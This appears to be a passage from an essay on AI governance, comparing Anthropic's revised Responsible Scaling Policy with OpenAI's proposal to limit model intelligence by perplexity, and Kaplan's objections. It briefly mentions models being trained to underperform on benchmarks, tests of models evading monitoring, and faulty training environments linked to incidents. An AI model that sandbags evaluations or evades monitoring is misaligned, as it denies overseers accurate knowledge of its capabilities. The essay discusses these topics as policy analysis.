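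Within a year, Anthropic had trouble meeting some of the policy's numerical requirements. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the warning tests and the danger. In one area, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish that margin, and it conceded that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

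The three-day delay did no obvious harm. It came to light because "three months" is easy to check, whereas "regular" testing would have set no deadline to miss. The buffer is more worrying, because the company had promised a precise number without knowing how to measure it.

A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. The policy's third level of security, which protects a model from theft, had an explicit exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level of protection.

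Then, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording on pauses, which makes a comparison possible with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Subject | Original policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures fall behind | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | On its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
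| Status of the company's safety goals | Protections required at each level | "Not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Evidence of safety | The listed protections are in place | A developer should make "a strong argument" |

The original made a weaker commitment than is commonly thought, because "implicitly requires" is an indirect way to make a promise. But it at least linked a condition to an action.

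Anthropic's main reason was that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". In remarks quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept some commitments for cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

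Anthropic's second reason was that AI was developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous or which protections would be enough. This is close to Kaplow's point about the cost of writing rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He also thought the company had changed earlier requirements when they became inconvenient. But he credited the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

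A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change. It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but that readers had come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", a commitment the company couldn't later abandon. This is a fair reading of the text but an awkward defence, because it means the firm wording had led people to expect more than the company had promised.

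Even the new policy has a threshold that looks precise. It applies once a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity might not double the rate of improvement, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. It had already admitted in February that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

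In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic replaced rules with standards. That would be a reasonable trade if someone outside the company decided whether an argument was "strong". Anthropic agrees that third parties should eventually do this for the whole industry. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. An outside review still doesn't amount to a veto. SB 53 may not provide that check either, because Anthropic addresses the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, which leaves it freer to revise the RSP.

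### A number for intelligence

If competition makes companies abandon their own rules, they could try to agree on shared ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles for all the leading laboratories. Downes (2026) quotes the first as "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the second, a laboratory should demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before it passes each threshold.

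"There should be" doesn't identify who must act, "evolving" allows the limits to change, and nobody is assigned to judge what is "sufficient". The new part is the suggested measure, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since four of the seven parts in the rewritten principle 10 are missing or undecided.

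Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step the model gives a probability to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Researchers usually measure them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text.

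Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before the essay. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this one process of prediction, so laboratories should track it and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they help its competitors. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

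Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's, but found three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He used OpenAI's own models to show this, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

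| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, he thinks a laboratory could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had raised a related problem, that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a model has a perplexity of 4 on a text of 1,000 tokens, making the tokens twice as long would leave 500 tokens and raise the perplexity to 16, even if the model predicted the whole text equally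 well. Measuring per character would correct for token length, but not for differences in training data.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and thinks faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

These objections rule out loss as the only limit. But Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Laboratories could game some of these too, for example by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks, and the last will probably be hard to measure, given Anthropic's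 trouble with "two years into one". Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to verify the results, which may matter more than the choice of measurements.

The proposal has already had one useful effect. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures and complained that it hadn't named a concrete alternative. Four days later Anthropic published the figures and named an alternative. If the proposal had been a vaguer call for "responsible progress", Kaplan would have had nothing to correct.

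### The case for staying vague

In January 2017, nobody at Asilomar could have written a good test for an AI agent. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out five months later. The vague wording of principle 10 still applies to an agent running overnight on a company's servers, whereas a precise version would probably have been about robots or game-playing programs and would now be only of historical interest.

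Numbers in laws can go out of date even faster. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than the 10²⁶ calculations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. If he counted training the way the law does, the threshold excludes most of the recent models from one of the companies it was written for.

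Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training yield very different amounts of capability for the same computing power, so a single compute total can be misleading.

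Another reason for vague wording is that people disagree about values. A nursing home in Osaka and one in Naples may want different things from a care robot, and a single measure of "human values" would impose one home's answer on the other. General wording lets each home decide. It also lets people who disagree about the details begin to work together, which was most of what Asilomar could realistically achieve.

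This is a good argument for keeping aims vague, but not for keeping procedures vague. Principles can require a company to keep a timestamped log, retest an agent every six months, report an incident within 15 days and give its reasons when it weakens a promise, without settling the nature of human values or predicting the next training method. Such duties can stay much the same when the technology changes. They don't make a system aligned, but a developer that neglects them can't blame unclear wording.
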